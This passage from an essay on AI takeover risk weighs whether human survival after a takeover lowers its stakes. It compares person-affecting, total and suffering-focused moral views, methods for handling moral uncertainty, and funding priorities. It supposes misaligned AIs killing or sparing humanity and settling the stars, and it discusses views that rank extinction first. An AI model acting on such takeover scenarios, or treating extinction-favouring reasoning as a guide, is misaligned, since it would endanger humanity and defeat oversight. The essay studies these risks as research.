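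Denkenberger's reply assumes that a takeover now would remove that 1% chance. If survivors of a takeover had the same 1% chance of lasting control, preventing the takeover would add no expected value on the total view. The value of prevention therefore depends on how the survivors' chance compares with the chance humans would have had without a takeover.

A 10% chance of recovery can matter much more if humans who avoid a takeover might lose control later anyway. If they were certain to keep control, a 10% chance that survivors of a takeover regain control and keep it would give a survival share of 0.1. If they had only a 20% chance of keeping it, the survivors' chance would be half as large as theirs, so the survival share would be 0.5. In the middle setting, the ratio would fall from 0.925 to 0.625.

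## Counting suffering first

If survivors of an AI takeover regained control and settled the stars, someone who holds the total view would be relieved, but someone who puts preventing suffering first might not be, because a larger civilization could contain more suffering. If one in a million of its 10²³ people suffered severely, that would be 10¹⁷ people, about 12 million times as many as are alive today. On some moral views, that future would be worse than an empty universe even if everyone else lived wonderfully.

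Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, count this future as an s-risk, or risk of astronomical suffering, even though most people in it are happy. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept it for the sake of so many good lives. They would reject a future in which unhappy lives outnumbered happy ones across all of history, as would people with most other moral views. People with suffering-focused views can also reject a future that contains far more happiness than misery.

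### How much happiness can outweigh suffering

On a weighted view, happiness counts but suffering counts for more. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The term "lexical" comes from dictionary order, in which every word starting with A comes before every word starting with B, whatever letters follow.

On a weighted view, it takes w units of happiness to make up for one equally intense unit of suffering. If everyone in a future is either very happy or just as intensely miserable, that future is better than an empty one only if the share of people who are miserable is below 1 / (1 + w).

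| Weight on suffering (w) | Miserable share at which the future is no better than nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 (classical utilitarianism) | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Lexical view | Any share, if the misery is extreme |

Sotala and Gloor describe several intuitions that lead people towards the lower rows. One is Narveson's idea that we have no duty to create happy people. Another, which Epicureans and many Buddhists share, is that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, so a universe with nobody in it lacks nothing. The philosopher David Pearce expresses the lexical intuition when he writes that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

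Weighted and lexical views both have awkward implications. On a weighted view, enough people with barely pleasant lives can outweigh any number of people in agony, however high w is. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A lexical view avoids it but needs a threshold. Enough pleasure can then outweigh a pain just below the threshold but not one just above it, even though the two feel almost the same. If even a tiny chance of extreme suffering takes priority, a lexical view also favors a dull, safe world over a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single person is tortured.

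In practice, giving suffering a high weight and giving it lexical priority often lead to much the same conclusions about the far future. This is because, among 10²³ people, some will probably suffer terribly unless someone takes great care to prevent it.

### Superintelligence as cause or cure

A civilization could cause suffering on this scale without any AI takeover. Sotala and Gloor point out that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and that modern farming mistreats enormous numbers of animals. They also worry that competition can force people to give up some of their values or lose to rivals who do. A superintelligence with good values could prevent much of this if it became the world's highest decision-maker, but one that did not care about suffering could cause a great deal more, for instance by building workers that feel pain.

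People who fear s-risks therefore have a strong reason to want AI aligned, but Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of utopia might cause much more suffering than one whose goals are completely unlike ours. An AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstands happiness would create far more minds that could suffer than an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

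Suppose ten indifferent AIs would each cause 1 unit of suffering, for a total of 10. Alignment work turns nine of them into well-aligned AIs that cause 0.1 units each, and the tenth into a near miss. The nine successes now cause 0.9 units in total, so the work reduces suffering only if the near miss causes less than 9.1 units. Someone who thinks a near miss could be a hundred times as bad as an indifferent AI should hesitate to support this work, even though it succeeds 90% of the time.

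Some safety work avoids this problem by preparing for failure. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a modest fallback goal, which would take over if its main goal failed certain safety checks. They also discuss a proposal by Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete description of human values, since a small error could then make it pursue the opposite of those values. These measures would help people with almost any moral view, though they matter most to those who put suffering first.

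### Four futures in order

To rank the outcomes of a takeover, we need to compare them with a human-led future and with one in which nobody settles the stars. The numbers below are invented. We assume that an expanding civilization has 10²³ members, of whom one in ten million suffers severely if humans are in charge and one in a million if an AI is. We also assume that an AI that spares humanity leaves eight billion people on Earth, a tenth of whom suffer severely.

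| Future, from least to most suffering | Severe sufferers at any one time |
|---|---|
| Humans die out and nobody replaces them | 0 |
| Humans settle the stars | 10¹⁶ |
| An AI kills everyone and settles the stars | 10¹⁷ |
| An AI spares humanity and settles the stars | 10¹⁷ + 800 million |

The zero in the first row is doubtful because it leaves out animals. If wild animals suffer a great deal, their suffering would continue for hundreds of millions of years after humans died out, and Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could end it. But humans might also take wildlife to other planets. The first two rows would swap places if humans relieved more suffering than they caused, or if another species or aliens would otherwise settle the stars and behave worse.

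The order of the second and third rows depends on whether humans or AIs would run the crueler civilization. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to expect less cruelty from humans, who evolved to feel empathy and have an interest in helping each other, whereas an AI in sole control might need neither. But an AI might run its civilization with machines that feel nothing, while humans might deliberately create vast numbers of conscious minds and neglect some of them. There is historical evidence for both views, since humans abolished slavery in most places and then built factory farms.

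The last two rows barely differ, because even if the AI tortured all eight billion survivors, they would add less than a ten-millionth to the number of sufferers. The survivors' lives could decide the ranking if the AI's own civilization contained no suffering, or if the AI made vast numbers of copies of them. They could also decide it on a lexical view that gives the worst suffering absolute priority, if nobody else suffered as badly.

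Survivors' lives need not count against survival, either. If 90% of them are happy and 10% are as miserable as the rest are happy, their lives are good overall on a weighted view with w below 9. More importantly, an AI that spares people may treat other beings better too. If AIs that spared humanity caused even 1% less suffering elsewhere, there would be 10¹⁵ fewer sufferers, over a million times the 800 million on Earth. The last two rows would then swap places.

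### Why AI is the exception

In 2018 Gloor considered what suffering-focused views imply for people choosing what to work on. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote his tentative conclusion that, on these views, most efforts to prevent extinction are unpromising and some may do harm. Preventing extinction makes space settlement more likely, and he doubted that benefits such as greater stability and fewer arms races would make up for this. He made an exception for AI alignment.

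We can see why with a short calculation. Suppose human expansion would cause one unit of suffering. If humans die out, there is a chance p that another civilization expands instead, and it would cause x units. Preventing extinction then reduces suffering only if

p × x > 1

On MacAskill's rough figures from the previous section, there is about a 75% chance that another species or aliens would eventually replace us after a disaster such as a pandemic. The replacement would have to cause at least a third more suffering than humans for preventing the disaster to reduce suffering. If the chance were only 10%, it would have to cause more than ten times as much. After an AI takeover, the chance of replacement is close to 100%, because the AI is already here and would probably expand. Preventing the takeover therefore reduces suffering if the AI would cause even slightly more of it than humans.

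The calculation leaves out disasters that kill billions but not everyone. Gloor allows for these because preventing them could also prevent a more violent and less cooperative recovery. That benefit is real on suffering-focused views, but it is hard to weigh against the greater chance of expansion.

### The case that preventing extinction helps anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic. They argue that future people or AIs might share our values or, like a paperclip maximizer, be indifferent to them, but are very unlikely to want the exact opposite. They conclude that anyone who deliberately shapes minds will create happy ones far more often than miserable ones. Like Greenblatt, they expect minds created for their own sake to matter far more than those created as workers.

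This argument is good on the total view but weaker on views that give suffering a high weight. A civilization that devotes a thousand times as many resources to bliss as to cruelty can still cause vast suffering as a side effect, the way farming does now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that human expansion looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views if the universe would otherwise stay empty.

They reply that humans might discover that the universe already contains a great deal of suffering, and relieve it. They give this a 20% chance, which they call a wild guess, and suppose that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relief. They also guess that future people would spend 40 times as much on helping others as on deliberately harming them. In expectation, relief then gets about 5% of the resources spent on helping others, and harm gets an amount equal to about 2.5%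 of them, so humans would prevent twice as much suffering as they caused.

The answer depends heavily on the guess that the ratio is 40. At a ratio of about 20, relief and harm are equal. At 10, relief is about 4.5% and harm about 9%, so humans make things worse. A high ratio may also be misleading, because people who spread life out of kindness could still increase suffering. The guess gives someone with a suffering-focused view a reason to be less pessimistic, but not enough reason to change their position.

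Another hope is that humanity could survive now and decide later, with more wisdom, whether to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little. They illustrate why with made-up values for the future, assuming each combination in the table is equally likely.

| Who controls the future | If the suffering-focused view is right | If a balanced view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent rulers | −100 | −5 |
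| Good rulers | −10, or 0 if they choose not to expand | 100 |

The option to stop raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. It helps only in the cell where good rulers learn that expansion is a mistake. The main danger is indifferent rulers, who would expand anyway.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect efforts to prevent extinction to prevent smaller disasters and encourage international cooperation. They conclude that preventing extinction is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences. On the most skeptical view they consider, they think work aimed narrowly at preventing extinction looks roughly neutral, while preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably still good. They therefore agree with Gloor about AI, though they disagree about much else.

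Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, objects to adding up benefits and harms. He argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad. In his example, we may drive a little too fast to get an injured stranger to a hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Similarly, he thinks the happiness of future people cannot justify a greater risk that others will live in agony, and that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase that risk.

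His objection is most convincing when the only reason to prevent extinction is to create more happy people. Preventing a takeover that would kill eight billion people is much more like driving to the hospital.

### When the stakes change sign

On a suffering-focused view, the stakes of a takeover can be negative, meaning that preventing it would make the future worse. This can be true even if humans would create far more happiness than the AI.

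Suppose that under human control 90% of people are very happy, 1% suffer just as intensely and the rest feel neither. Under AI rule, only 10% are very happy, while 0.2% suffer if the AI is mild and 2% if it is harsh. Each percent of the population that is happy adds 1 point, and each percent that suffers subtracts w points. Human control is then worth 90 − w, the mild AI's future 10 − 0.2w and the harsh AI's future 10 − 2w.

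| Weight on suffering (w) | Value under human control | Stakes if the AI is mild | Stakes if the AI is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 79.2 | 81 |
| 100 | −10 | 0 | 180 |
| 1,000 | −910 | −720 | 1,080 |

If the AI is mild, the stakes fall as the weight on suffering rises, and become negative above a weight of 100. But if the AI is harsh, the stakes keep rising with the weight. Someone with a weight of 1,000 thinks human control is terrible in both cases, but still has a strong reason to prevent a takeover by the harsh AI. Whether prevention is worthwhile therefore depends on how harsh the AI would be, as well as on the value of human control.

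We rarely know which kind of AI would take over. With a weight of 1,000, the average stakes are positive if the chance of a harsh AI is above 40%. They are 180 at a 50% chance and −180 at 30%. Two people with the same moral view could therefore disagree about whether to prevent a takeover because one thinks a harsh AI is slightly more likely.

If the AI expands and its treatment of humans is weak evidence of how it treats other minds, the chance of extinction, e, makes almost no difference, as on the total view. This example therefore leaves it out.

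### Whether these views welcome extinction

Many people reject suffering-focused views because they seem to imply that we should be glad if humanity died out. The table of four futures does rank extinction with no successor as the best. Someone who was certain that only suffering matters, and that animals and aliens don't change the ranking, would have to agree.

However, someone can rank an outcome first without being willing to bring it about. Sotala and Gloor point out that a person can think it is no loss never to be born, yet think it is bad to be killed against one's wishes. Knutsson's objection to imposing serious risks on people without their consent also applies to anyone who would endanger humanity to reduce suffering.

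Cooperation is another reason. Most people want humanity to continue, and those who want to reduce suffering need their help. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other, so that people with different values can support it. Anyone who tried to hasten extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and a failed attempt could leave a violent world in which terrible futures were more likely.

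Some people with these views also doubt their own conclusions. Pearce thinks contemplating the destruction of civilization is not fruitful, because we don't yet know what our successors could do to relieve suffering. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, no longer supports work against extinction risks other than AI, and advises people who share his values to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

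These replies are about what people should do, so they don't change the ranking of the futures. A critic can fairly say that the ranking is still unattractive, but the problem is not unique to suffering-focused views. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that even people who accept the usual longtermist values can reach a similar conclusion if they are cautious about risk. Suppose the human future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 20, which is better than extinction at 0. Someone who gives the bad outcome twice its normal weight would value that future at (60 − 80) / 1.4, or about −14, and would prefer extinction.

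In any case, an AI takeover would be a poor way to get the outcome these views rank first. It would probably lead to one of the two futures in which an AI settles the stars, and people who put suffering first have good reason to fear both.

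## Combining the moral views in one estimate

Human survival can halve the stakes of an AI takeover on a person-affecting view, but it barely changes them on the total view, and its effect is unclear on suffering-focused views. Many people are unsure which view is right, and philosophers disagree about how to act under this moral uncertainty.

To compare the main methods, we need a credence for each view, meaning how likely someone thinks that view is to be right. The calculations below use 50% for a person-affecting view, 40% for the longtermist total view and 10% for a suffering-focused view. These credences are illustrative and no survey or argument supports them, so readers should substitute their own.

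### The three views side by side

The table measures the stakes in people living good lives at one time, using the middle survival odds.

| Moral view | Stakes if every takeover kills everyone | Stakes with the middle survival odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 8 billion | 4.1 billion | 0.51 |
| Longtermist (total view) | 10²³ | 10²³ minus about 6 billion | 1.00 |
| Suffering-focused | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | None |

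The first row assumes survivors live as long and as well as they would have under human control. The second assumes they never regain control and that the AI's civilization has no value of its own. The zeros in the third row are placeholders, because the stakes on a suffering-focused view could be positive or negative.

The simplest method is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be right. Here that is the person-affecting view, so the ratio is 0.51. But if its 50% is split into 25% for the narrow version and 25% for the wide version, the total view becomes the most likely one and the ratio rises to 1, although nobody has changed their mind. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the same objection and add that this method ignores how much is at stake on the other views.

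### Adding the raw values

Another method treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. We multiply the stakes on each view by the credence in that view and add the results. If every takeover kills everyone, this gives

(0.5 × 8 × 10⁹) + (0.4 × 10²³) ≈ 4 × 10²²

With the middle survival odds, the total falls by about 4 billion, or one part in ten trillion. The change is so small because the longtermist row is much larger than the others. Even for someone who gave the total view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right and was otherwise sure of the person-affecting view, the longtermist row would contribute over ten times as much as the person-affecting row.

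Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, call this "overpowering" and show that it can happen with much smaller numbers. They suppose that humanity will last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, and consider a policy that would reduce the lifetime well-being of everyone now alive by 0.1% and cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The policy does net harm on a person-affecting view, but its net benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as that harm. Adding the credence-weighted values therefore favors the policy as long as the credence in the total view is more than about 1% of the credence in the person-affecting view.

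The total view does not always dominate the combined estimate. In the last section's invented example, a takeover adds 9 × 10¹⁶ severe sufferers. Even at a credence of 10%, the suffering-focused row would outweigh the longtermist one if preventing one person's severe suffering mattered more than creating about 4 million happy lives. On a lexical view, it matters more than creating any number of happy lives, so any nonzero credence in that view would determine the result. If the AI would cause less suffering than humans, the result would favor letting the takeover happen.

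Many people think a method must be wrong if it lets an unlikely view decide everything, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) illustrates it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure that he should lie, but has a 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he weights each view's values by his credence and adds them up, letting the ten people die comes out better. If he also has some credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, the sum is undefined and he can't use it to choose.

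They reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since there is presumably some tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife. Whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for morality too. This is a reasonable defense of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution for either.

Greaves and Ord reply, more practically, that an honest inquirer should probably give the total view a credence of at least 1%. Acting on a 1% chance is like insuring a house, whereas acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance is like handing your wallet to a mugger who promises an astronomical reward. This is a good reason to let a 40% credence in the total view count for a lot, but it doesn't show that the other views should count for almost nothing. Greaves and Ord also accept that someone could reasonably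 reject the whole method because of results like these.

A separate objection is that the views may have no common scale. Suppose one group has four people with a well-being of 50 each, and another has 16 people with 25 each. The first group has the higher average and the second has the higher total, 400 against 200. Someone who finds the average view and the total view equally plausible might add up the differences and choose the second group, because a gain of 200 in the total is larger than a loss of 25 in the average. But we could multiply all the averages by a million without changing how the average view ranks anything, and then that person would choose the first group.

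We can put two moral views on the same scale by finding something they value equally. The person-affecting and total views seem to agree about the value of helping someone who is already alive, and disagree only about whether future people count. The table uses the value of helping an existing person as its common unit. We could instead assume that a takeover that kills everyone is equally bad on both views. Each existing life would then matter about 12 trillion times as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view, and the two rows of the table would be equal.

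*Moral Uncertainty* suggests that people who are unsure how to compare two views should split their credence between the possible scales, but the result depends on which view's unit we keep fixed. If someone gives the equal scale a 10% chance and the table's scale a 90% chance, the ratio is about 0.95 when everything is measured in the total view's units and almost exactly 1 in the person-affecting view's units.

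### Scaling the stakes first

We can prevent swamping by scaling the stakes before adding them. If we set the stakes of a takeover that kills everyone to 1 on both the person-affecting and the total view, and keep the suffering-focused row at zero, the combined stakes are

(0.5 × 1) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.90

With the middle survival odds, they are

(0.5 × 0.51) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) ≈ 0.66

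Preventing a takeover is then worth about 27% less than it would be if every takeover killed everyone.

The scaled numbers also help when the views disagree about a decision, such as whether to delay AI. On a person-affecting view, a year's delay loses up to 62 million lives, or 0.0078 on the new scale. On the total view, the loss is almost zero. With the credences above, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of takeover by more than 0.43 percentage points when every takeover kills everyone, or by more than 0.59 points with the middle survival odds. Someone certain of the person-affecting view would require a larger cut in both cases.

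The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind, which treats every moral theory's best available option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who thinks the rule is arbitrary. He asks why we should equalize the gap between the best and worst options rather than the gap between the best and average ones.

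Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. This makes little difference here. With the middle survival odds, equalizing the variance across three outcomes (human control, survival under AI rule and extinction) makes the combined stakes 0.71 times what they would be if every takeover killed everyone, compared with 0.73 under the simpler rule.

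The choice of benchmark matters much more. We set the stakes to 1 for a takeover that kills everyone, then allowed for survival. If we instead rescaled the stakes for each decision, the person-affecting stakes would still be 1 with the middle survival odds, so the total would return to 0.90 and survival would make no difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that rescaling for each decision can also lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

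They therefore recommend a single scale that covers every decision a person might face. This could give the longtermist row more weight, because someone who holds the total view may think very few other decisions matter nearly as much as preventing a takeover. If that row counted five times as much, the ratio would be 0.90.

### Letting the views bargain

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament in the mind of the person deciding, instead of adding up values. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Here, that means 50 person-affecting delegates, 40 longtermists and 10 who put suffering first. They negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, since its delegates think any option with a few votes might win. In fact, the option with the most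 votes always wins, so the person never acts on a proposal that almost all the delegates reject.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the parliament with a market. Each view has a representative who receives a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view, and who can spend that share or make deals with the other representatives.

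Suppose a foundation with these credences has $10 million. The person-affecting representative gets $5 million, the longtermist $4 million and the suffering-focused representative $1 million. We leave that last share aside. In this invented example, each million spent on preventing takeovers saves 300 living people in expectation if every takeover kills everyone, and about 154 under the middle survival odds. A million spent on malaria nets saves 200.

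If every takeover kills everyone, both representatives fund prevention, which gets $9 million. With the middle odds, the person-affecting representative switches to nets and prevention gets only $4 million. The possibility of survival therefore cuts prevention's budget by more than half, although it reduces the scaled stakes by only 27%. But if nets saved only 100 people per million dollars, prevention would get $9 million in both cases.

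The representatives might do better by cooperating. Suppose a project to stop AI-designed diseases saves 190 living people per million dollars, and the longtermist thinks a dollar spent on it is 70% as valuable as a dollar spent on preventing takeovers. If both representatives put all their money into the project, they save 1,710 people instead of about 1,600, and the longtermist gets the equivalent of $6.3 million spent on preventing takeovers instead of $4 million.

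When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). Multiplying one side's numbers by a trillion does not change which deal wins. The two sides therefore need no common scale, and a view gets no extra influence by attaching enormous numbers to everything.

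However, the outcome depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers several possibilities, including doing nothing and choosing one view at random in proportion to its credence. None is obviously right, and under some of them an unlikely view can still dominate. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that each representative would spend their own share. This assumption is natural for a budget, but harder to apply to an indivisible decision, such as whether to launch a superintelligence.

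The outcome also depends on how many decisions the representatives consider at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn between a utilitarian view and a common-sense view. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. The first decision matters more on the common-sense view, and the second matters more on the utilitarian view. Under Nash's rule, Jenny should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, she can refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both views.

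Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament voting on one issue at a time can make inconsistent choices. They point out that considering a whole lifetime of decisions at once would solve this but is impossible in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of scaling values and then adding them up.

### Which inputs matter most

Bargaining produces a decision instead of a number, and if we add raw values, only the inputs to the longtermist row affect the total. The comparisons below therefore use the scaled method, starting from the combined stakes of 0.66.

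The table shows how survival odds interact with life expectancy under human control. In every row, survivors of a takeover get 40 years.

| Life under human control | Low (25% killed) | Middle (51% killed) | High (95% killed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 1,400 years | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The survival odds matter a great deal in the top row and much less in the other two. We scale the person-affecting stakes of a takeover that kills everyone to 1 in both the top and bottom rows, although such a takeover is 35 times as bad in the bottom row when measured in years of life.

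The next table ranks the inputs by how much the combined stakes change when each input is varied alone. The last column gives the change before rounding.

| Input | Range | Combined stakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an AI civilization compared with a human one | 0 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Survival odds | Low to high | 0.53 to 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Years of life under human control | 40 to 1,400 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.24 |
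| Scaled stakes on the suffering-focused view | −1 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Credence in the total view, with the person-affecting view getting the rest of the 90% | 20% to 60% | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Chance that survivors regain control | 0 to 50% | 0.66 to 0.51 | 0.15 |

The ranking of the inputs depends on the range we give each one, and the widest range is in the first row, for the value of an AI civilization. The combined stakes fall to 0.26 only if an AI civilization is as good as a human one. One reason to take this possibility seriously, given in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is that people might protect wild places that an AI would fill with computers running happy minds. If we cap the value at 0.5, the combined stakes change by 0.20, and the survival odds become the most important input.

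Changing one input at a time can also mislead because some inputs are correlated, as human survival and the AI's values probably are. With both the low death toll and an AI civilization half as good as ours, the combined stakes fall to about 0.33, lower than with either change alone.

The estimate gives mixed support to Redwood Research's claim that the death toll should hardly affect what people do. With the illustrative credences and 40-year lives, preventing a takeover is worth about 60% more if it would kill 90% of people than if it would kill 25%, which is enough to change many decisions. If people have a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years under human control, preventing the deadlier takeover is worth only about 9% more.

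## From stakes to priorities

In the combined estimate, the middle odds of human survival after an AI takeover lower the stakes by about 27%. That alone doesn't settle whether to spend less on preventing a takeover, because the good that an extra dollar or researcher does also depends on tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much progress more work would make, and neglectedness is how little other people are already doing. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful jobs.

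A common rule of thumb is to multiply the stakes by tractability and neglectedness. If the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the budget, a 27% fall in the stakes has the same effect as a 37% rise in the budget, because 1 / 1.37 is 0.73. Resources can differ between fields by far more than that. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into stopping a small group of people from using AI to seize extreme power. Even a tenfold gap would affect the choice between those two causes much more than the odds of survival do.

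Survival can also change tractability and neglectedness. If people might live through a takeover, there is useful work to do on how many survive and how the AI treats them, and few people do it. But a less deadly danger might attract fewer allies.

### When a lower death toll changes a decision

Greenblatt wrote in his notes for Redwood Research that it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. To test this, the table compares the value of preventing the deadlier takeover with that of preventing the milder one. The rows for the total view compare a 90% chance of extinction with a 10% chance.

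| Moral view | Value of preventing the deadlier takeover, relative to the milder one |
|---|---|
| Person-affecting, survivors live as well as under human control | 3.6 times |
| Person-affecting, survivors get 40 years instead of 1,400 | 1.02 times |
| Total view, survivors never regain control | 1.00 times |
| Total view, survivors have a 10% chance of regaining control | 1.09 times |
| Suffering-focused, the AI settles the stars either way | about the same |
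| Combined estimate, 40-year lives | 1.6 times |

Greenblatt's claim holds in four of the six rows. It fails clearly in the first, which partly affects the combined estimate. But a factor of 3.6 changes a decision only when the options are within a factor of 3.6 of each other. That may be true for a donor who counts only living people and is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. It probably isn't true for governments, because by their own standards they underspend on catastrophes by a much larger factor.

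### The case that needs no future generations

US agencies estimate how much citizens would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and express this as the "value of a statistical life", around $10 million. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill used this figure to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them.

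If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among about 340 million Americans. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $3.4 trillion. The same cut is worth about $1.7 trillion if a takeover would kill 51% of people, and about $850 billion if it would kill 25%. Even the lowest figure is far more than any government spends on the problem.

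Shulman and Thornley make a fuller version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. They then calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

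However, Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which could include a takeover that killed nobody. Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as the chance of five billion deaths. If AI catastrophes killed only 25% of people on average, the risk to the average American would be about 0.7% instead of 1%, still around seven times the risk from cars. If they killed 51%, the risk would hardly change from 1%. Their argument therefore holds even if an AI might spare most people.

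They think democracies should prefer this argument to the longtermist one. A government that gave full weight to every possible future person would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay that counts years of life lost, also concludes that reducing existential risk is fairly cost-effective even when future generations are left out of the calculation.

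Tremlett objects that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs. *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric*, a short online essay, objects that the US government uses the figure inconsistently, since the Department of Transportation values a life at $13.2 million but the average fine for a death at work is $12,000. This objection is weaker, because a fine is a poor measure of what a government would pay to prevent a death. Even at a tenth of the official value, cutting the risk of takeover by 0.1 points is worth about $170 billion in the middle setting.

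### Who would help

In the same symposium, one participant suggested that more people will work to prevent extinction than to improve the far future. With more allies, extinction work would then be more tractable but also less neglected.

MacAskill agreed and thought neglectedness mattered more. He expects society to spend heavily once the danger looks real, but sees almost no interest in, for example, making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. He also warned against dismissing a new field as intractable. A decade ago he was skeptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but dozens of organizations now work on it. The philanthropic adviser Tyler John was more cautious. He described attempts to change the long-term future as roughly "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. Many powerful people also want power, so this work may face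 more competition than it seems.

Hutchinson doubts that extinction is the easier cause to rally people around. She suggests that longtermists may now emphasize extreme concentration of power partly because many people find it more plausible than extinction.

Governments could also become allies without expecting anyone to die. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between racing to superintelligence and agreeing to a moratorium, and finds that a moratorium serves a country's own interests if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the other things at stake. A government that loses power to an AI loses nearly everything it cares about, even if all its citizens are well. The paper argues that governments increasingly see the danger this way, citing expert statements, opinion polls and official summits. These show concern but are weak evidence that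 any country would give up a lead.

### The rule of avoiding existential catastrophe

Many longtermists set priorities with a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok and thinks every AI takeover is an existential catastrophe, even if people survive, can therefore ignore the odds of survival.

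In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule by dividing an action's value into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid it. An action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, and its value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. In their earlier example, the strong world government has an existential impact of 1 and a trajectory impact of −5 if the future is worth 100 without it. Maxipok still recommends it because the rule counts only existential impact.

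Bostrom's rule would still work if nearly every future were either wonderful or close to worthless, since we could then change only the chance of getting a wonderful one. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to believe this. One is that every decent civilization might drift towards the best one. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it. Another is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make every future without it nearly worthless in comparison. They are unsure about this, but they point out that groups with different values might divide the stars between them, and the future could then have any fraction of the best possible value.

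The same is true after a takeover. Several AIs with different values might share the stars, or one AI might give humans a few galaxies. But the formula above treats every catastrophe as worth zero, so it leaves out any benefit from making a takeover less bad. If Z is the average value of the future after a catastrophe, the full formula is

(P₁ − P₀) × (K₀ − Z₀) + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀) + (1 − P₁) × (Z₁ − Z₀)

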